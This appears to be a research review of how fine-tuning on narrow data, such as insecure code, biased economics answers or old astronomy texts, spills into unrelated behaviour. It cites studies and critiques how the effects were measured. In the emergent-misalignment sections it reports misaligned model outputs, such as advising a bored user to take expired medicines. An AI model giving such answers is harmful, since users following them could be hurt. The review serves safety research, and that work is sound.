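In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every training answer was code with a security flaw, and none mentioned the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. On eight questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the base model never did. For example, it suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines to take. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

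As in EMERGE, one comparison model was trained on secure code and another on insecure code that users explicitly ask for. A third was trained to comply with harmful requests, to test whether the effect is only that the model refuses less often.

None of them became misaligned in a similar way. The insecure-code model still usually refused harmful requests, so its misalignment was not simply a loss of refusals. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the training answers matters, not just their content. But insecure code is less surprising when a user has asked for it, so the comparison model trained on requested insecure code may also have had less to learn, the problem Bostock noted.

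The effect was stronger on prompts that resembled the training data. Betley and colleagues also trained models to continue number sequences, using answers from a model instructed to be evil. These answers often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. The trained models gave misaligned answers most often when the test questions had the same structure as the training prompts. Models trained on ordinary number sequences gave almost no misaligned answers in any format. Similarly, every model trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when asked to use a Python template, including some that had seemed unaffected. These results fit spillover that weakens as prompts differ more from the training data, in format as well as subject.

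The researchers repeated the training five times on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, with both secure and insecure code. The two groups of models diverged after about 40 training steps, though even the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 10% of the time. These results and the comparison models are good evidence that the training content affected answers to unrelated questions. The 20% figure for GPT-4o is a poor estimate of how often misaligned answers occur, because the eight questions were chosen for their interesting answers.

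### How scoring changes the rate

Most of these rates come from a language model that judges each answer. Under the usual rule, which *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes, an answer is misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers with different judges and thresholds, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The rate depended partly on whether a score exactly on the threshold counted.

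A reader can't compare a 4% rate in one study with a 12% rate in another. Comparisons within a study are safer because the same judge scores both models.

Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two harmless but odd datasets. The model's coherent answers were misaligned 5.88% of the time after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and 4.52% of the time after training on scatological answers, as in Bostock's experiment. A rate of about 5% after harmful training is therefore weak evidence that the harmful content was responsible. GPT-4o's 20% is much higher, but the model and scoring method were different.

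Gupta and colleagues are also concerned that many studies use only about 50 test questions, and some fewer than ten, and that many use judge prompts with leading phrases such as "I am worried it might be harmful". They don't conclude that the effect is unreal, but they argue that a study claiming to have found a mechanism needs more evidence than one that only reports a behaviour.

In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost at once, but most of this apparent reversal came from a difference in response length between the datasets. After the researchers removed that difference while keeping the meaning, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles. They concluded that the effect is more brittle than earlier work implied.

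Domingues and colleagues found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour can misbehave in quite different ways, and that a model with a low overall rate can still show a large shift in one behaviour. They checked their judges against only one human annotator, so their scores are also somewhat uncertain.

### Predicting which questions the training will affect

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread of misalignment can be predicted before training starts. They took 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and kept only those that a small model answered harmfully when told to be evil, so that the scores had room to rise. They then measured how far the base model's activations on each prompt were from its average activations on the training prompts.

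After harmful fine-tuning, models gave the most harmful answers to the prompts closest to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 is a perfectly reversed order. For the base models, the correlation was only −0.07, so the training must have created most of the pattern.

The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, though the pattern held across many layers. In the three training sets of bad advice, the closest prompts were also more open-ended, so they may have left more room for a harmful answer. The fourth set, insecure code, gives cleaner evidence because its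 closest prompts were not more open-ended.

The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues changed the format while keeping the content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. They report that advice caused more misalignment than code, probably because the test questions resembled requests for advice.

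This is stronger evidence that spillover fades with distance than a comparison of one near and one remote subject would be, because the prompts cover a range of distances. It also lets researchers choose controls by first measuring distances in the base model, instead of relying on subject headings.

### Political views from economics questions

Harmless training data can change a model's behaviour on distant subjects. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned models on 200 dry economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers. They then tested the models on 500 prompts about topics ranging from criminal justice to technology habits. The models adopted the political leaning of their training data on topics far from economics. Datasets about musical taste and workplace finance had similar effects. One model gave extreme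 answers to harmless prompts 28% of the time.

The two opposed datasets make this more convincing than Terry's experiment with sports teams, where both models mostly shifted in the same direction. A general readiness to voice opinions can't explain why one model moved left and the other right. Putting a few of the examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, shifted answers in the same direction as fine-tuning did, but by less. The base model therefore already associated the economic answers with a wider set of views, and fine-tuning strengthened the effect.

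It is less clear whether this spillover is weaker on topics further from the training domain. Graham and colleagues count the topics on which a fine-tuned model differs significantly from the baseline, but this count doesn't show whether the model changed less on distant topics than on economics.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations, then asked them direct political questions and broader questions about their worldview. The effect of the training became smaller as the questions moved further from politics, but it still appeared in a practical task that measured gender bias.

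The same work got a different result when it used synthetic documents to implant information about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' attitudes changed on directly related questions but not on loosely related questions or practical tasks. The direct questions serve as a positive control, since they show that the training had an effect. The change seems confined, provided that the other tests could have detected a modest shift.

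### Factual accuracy in new subjects

Researchers can also reverse the usual design by keeping the test fixed and varying the subject of the training data. A model trained on the test's subject and a model trained on another subject then start from the same score and have the same room to improve. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) used this design with biographies, plots of books and films, and medical terms.

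The researchers had each model write descriptions and split them into single claims. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, marked some claims as false. The researchers removed those claims and trained the model on the rest. For new descriptions, the table gives the percentage of claims that a reference article supported. Each result after training is an average over three random seeds.

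| Model and test subject | Before | Trained on that subject | Trained on another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biographies | 29.6 | 76.6 | plots 68.6, medical 56.8 |
| Mistral 7B, plots | 13.6 | 70.9 | biographies 59.7, medical 54.1 |
| Mistral 7B, medical terms | 34.6 | 68.8 | biographies 53.6, plots 52.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, biographies | 31.6 | 65.9 | plots 55.2, medical 49.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, plots | 47.4 | 59.2 | biographies 53.2, medical 46.4 |
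| Llama 2 7B, medical terms | 33.2 | 65.1 | biographies 49.2, plots 45.2 |

Training on another subject improved accuracy in 11 of 12 cases, but always by less than training on the test subject. Mistral gained an average of 46 points when trained on the test subject and 32 when trained on another. Llama 2 gained 26 and 12. Most of these differences are much larger than the variation between seeds. On biographies, for example, Mistral scored 8.0 points higher after training on biographies than after training on plots (95% interval about 5 to 11). That interval accounts for variation between seeds but not for the choice of test questions.

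A large part of these gains may come from shorter answers. Mistral's biographies contained 63 claims on average before training and about 10 afterwards, and the trained model declined to answer 29% of the time. The researchers also trained a comparison model on descriptions that kept the same number of claims, but chosen at random instead of for truth. Its accuracy on biographies rose to 53.4%, an increase about half as large as the full gain.

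The tests on other subjects don't include this comparison model, so they can't show how much of the transfer comes from learning to prefer true claims. Shorter answers can't explain all of the transfer. Training on biographies raised the accuracy of Mistral's plot summaries from 13.6% to 59.7%, even though the summaries still contained 10 claims on average and the model rarely refused to answer.

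### Belief revision with little transfer

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, found a much more confined change. They tested whether models handle withdrawn evidence correctly. In one task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so B is still the right choice after the user withdraws B's priority. Across ten models, accuracy was 93.1% when the answer should change and only 46.7% when it should stay the same.

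Park and colleagues fine-tuned five of the models on this task and tested them on three other tasks. They also trained a separate version on each of those three. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, on the 500 cases in each test where the answer should stay the same. The intervals come from a t-test on the five models' contrasts.

| Test | Trained on the same task | Trained on the candidate task | Contrast (95% interval) |
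|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, logic | 36.1 | 6.0 | 30 (5 to 55) |
| ProofWriter, logic | 53.2 | 2.0 | 51 (35 to 67) |
| bAbI, keeping track of changing facts | 31.5 | 5.8 | 26 (−3 to 55) |

Most of the improvement stayed within the trained task. On bAbI, all five models gained more from training on the same task than from training on a different one, although the interval includes zero. The difference ranged from 4 to 64 points, partly because two models already scored about 90% and had little room to improve.

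Some of the small transfer may be only a new answering habit. After training on the candidate task, Gemma-3-4B improved by 23.4 points on FOLIO cases where the answer should stay the same, but lost 12.4 points on cases where it should change. The model had probably become more inclined to keep its first answer. Across the five models, the corresponding changes were +6.0 and -3.6 points.

### When the control domain is another task

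Steyvers and colleagues trained models to state their confidence on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia. The skill carried over to medicine, law and common misconceptions, but not to a new task.

One measure was how often the model gave higher confidence to a correct answer than to a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. For GPT-4.1-mini, this rose by 0.17 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.20) in the trained subjects and by 0.05 (0.02 to 0.07) in the new ones. The improvement therefore spread to the new subjects but was clearly smaller there, with a difference of 0.12 (about 0.08 to 0.16, calculated from the two intervals).

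The average gap between confidence and accuracy is harder to compare between the trained and new subjects because it started at such different levels. After training on all three original subjects, the gap fell from 0.59 to 0.06 in those subjects and from 0.22 to 0.19 in the new ones. The gap in the new subjects was too small to fall by as much as it did in the trained ones. But training removed about 90% of the gap in the trained subjects and only about 15% in the new ones, so the result is selective in both absolute and proportional terms. On common misconceptions, the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.18.

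In a second task, the model sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. Training on this task improved comparisons in new subjects. It did not improve the confidence the model stated in single answers. How well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones changed by −0.02 (−0.04 to 0.01), an interval that rules out more than a very small gain. Training the model to state its confidence didn't reliably improve comparisons either.

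A researcher who tested only new subjects would therefore conclude that the models had learned a general skill, while one who tested only the other task would conclude that the learning was narrow. A claim about confidence in general requires both kinds of control. Training on both tasks together gave broader gains in GPT-4.1-mini, but Llama 3.1 70B performed worse on comparisons after this joint training than after training on comparisons alone. The intervals account for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs.

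### Old astronomy and two separate changes

Fine-tuning can also change two features of the same answer by different amounts. In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on astronomy texts from before Copernicus. A judge model labelled whether each answer explained the sky with premodern ideas, such as celestial spheres, and whether it placed the Earth at the centre.

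| Percentage of answers | Base model | After 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Premodern explanation | 30.9 | 65.4 |
| Earth-centred, all answers | 8.2 | 15.9 |
| Sun-centred or moving Earth, all answers | 21.4 | 2.7 |
| Earth-centred, among premodern explanations | 24.3 | 23.5 |
| Sun-centred or moving Earth, among premodern explanations | 12.7 | 2.2 |

The paper also gives 35.2% for the first figure in the table, but this makes little difference. De Bernardis concludes that training mainly changed the style of explanation, while the position within each style stayed fairly stable. This fits the Earth-centred answers well, since they roughly doubled because premodern explanations roughly doubled, and the share of premodern explanations that were Earth-centred hardly changed.

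This account works less well for Sun-centred answers. If the positions taken within premodern explanations had stayed the same, Sun-centred answers from those explanations alone would have made up 8.3% of all answers (12.7% of 65.4%), but the actual total was 2.7%. Training therefore also made the model less likely to answer that the Earth moves, and its answers mostly became noncommittal instead.

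The prompts came in four groups, from direct astronomy questions to more general sentences. Premodern explanations became much more common in all four, so that change looks global. The increase in Earth-centred answers looks more confined, since they rose most on astronomy prompts and barely rose on general ones. However, De Bernardis wrote all the prompts in an old-fashioned style, so it is unclear from these results whether the model would answer a modern question the same way.

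The significance tests treat 560 pairs of answers as independent, although they come from only 112 prompts with five answers each. The explanation changed from modern to premodern in 141 pairs and in the other direction in 9. Counting each prompt's five answers as one would reduce this to about 28 changes against 2, which would still be significant. The position changed from Sun-centred to Earth-centred in only 19 pairs and in the other direction in 2, so that shift might not remain significant.

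### Why narrow training spreads

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, proposes that training on insecure code wears away a model's earlier safety training rather than teaching it to be harmful. The paper compares one Qwen model before instruction training, after it, and after further training on insecure code. The insecure-code version assigned about the same probability to harmful example answers as the version without instruction training, while the version with only instruction training assigned them a much lower probability.

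Erosion of safety training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues also trained a Qwen model that had never had instruction training, so it had little safety training to lose. It still gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. The researchers had to put the questions inside a web application's code to get usable answers, so the test was fairly close to the training format.

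A more general explanation is that different questions depend on the same weights. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues describe this in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* using gradients, which give the direction in which each example pushes the weights. Suppose a model has two weights and calculates $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Training it to give a value 10 higher for the input (1, 0) raises $w_1$ by 10. The output for (0, 1) stays the same, but the output for (0.6, 0.8) rises by 6 because that input also uses $w_1$.

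For larger models, Awasthi and colleagues proved a minimum amount of spillover. With their scaling constant set to 1, it is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\|f_{\text{after}}(x)-f_{\text{before}}(x)\|^2 \;\ge\; c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r_0\|}{\sigma}\right)^2 .$$

The left side is half the average squared change in the control outputs. On the right, $r_0$ is the error that training has to correct, $\sigma$ is the greatest sensitivity of the training outputs to a change in the weights, and $c$ is a constant. The overlap $\gamma$ measures how much the control outputs respond to the weight changes that training can make. If $\gamma$ is above zero, some spillover is unavoidable.

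Keeping the weights close to their starting values therefore does not prevent changes in the control outputs, because any movement large enough to correct the training answers also changes those outputs. The proof assumes few training examples and a squared-error loss, and the bound weakens as the training set grows. The experiments used linear and simple non-linear models, not language models.

In those experiments, gradient overlap predicted spillover, but the distance between inputs did not. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Li and colleagues, who measured distance between activations instead of inputs. Distance between activations may better predict which questions have overlapping gradients, but neither study tested this.

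### Ways to limit the spread

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate (the size of each training step) often prevents much of the damage outside the training domain. They trained models on medical calculations and on matching products to shopping searches, and used instruction following, mathematics and coding as controls. A learning rate of one millionth preserved general abilities much better than rates 5 to 20 times as high, usually with similar gains in the training domain.

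It did not always prevent the damage completely. For a fixed improvement $\Delta$ in the training domain, Lin and colleagues derived an upper limit on the general loss of

$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the effective step size and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the model and data. Smaller steps reduce only the second term, so even very small ones don't guarantee zero loss.

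They also compared several other remedies on the medical calculations, all at the low learning rate. The table shows average accuracy for three models.

| Method | Training domain | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.4% | 69.2% |
| Penalty on large weight changes | 50.6% | 69.7% |
| Less weight on tokens the model finds unlikely | 50.1% | 71.7% |
| Averaging the weights with the base model's | 19.8% | 72.7% |

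Every method here that preserved general abilities better than ordinary fine-tuning also produced less improvement in the training domain. Weight averaging gave the best general score, but only because the model had learned so little. Researchers should therefore compare these methods' control scores at similar levels of training-domain improvement.

Stopping training early may not let a model learn the trained task without wider changes in its behaviour. In the experiments of Betley and colleagues, models learned to write insecure code before their misalignment became detectable, but both kept increasing with further training. General ability tests can't show whether a remedy prevents these wider changes. A low learning rate might preserve a model's mathematical ability but still change the political opinions it expresses, so the controls also need to measure the behaviour likely to be affected.
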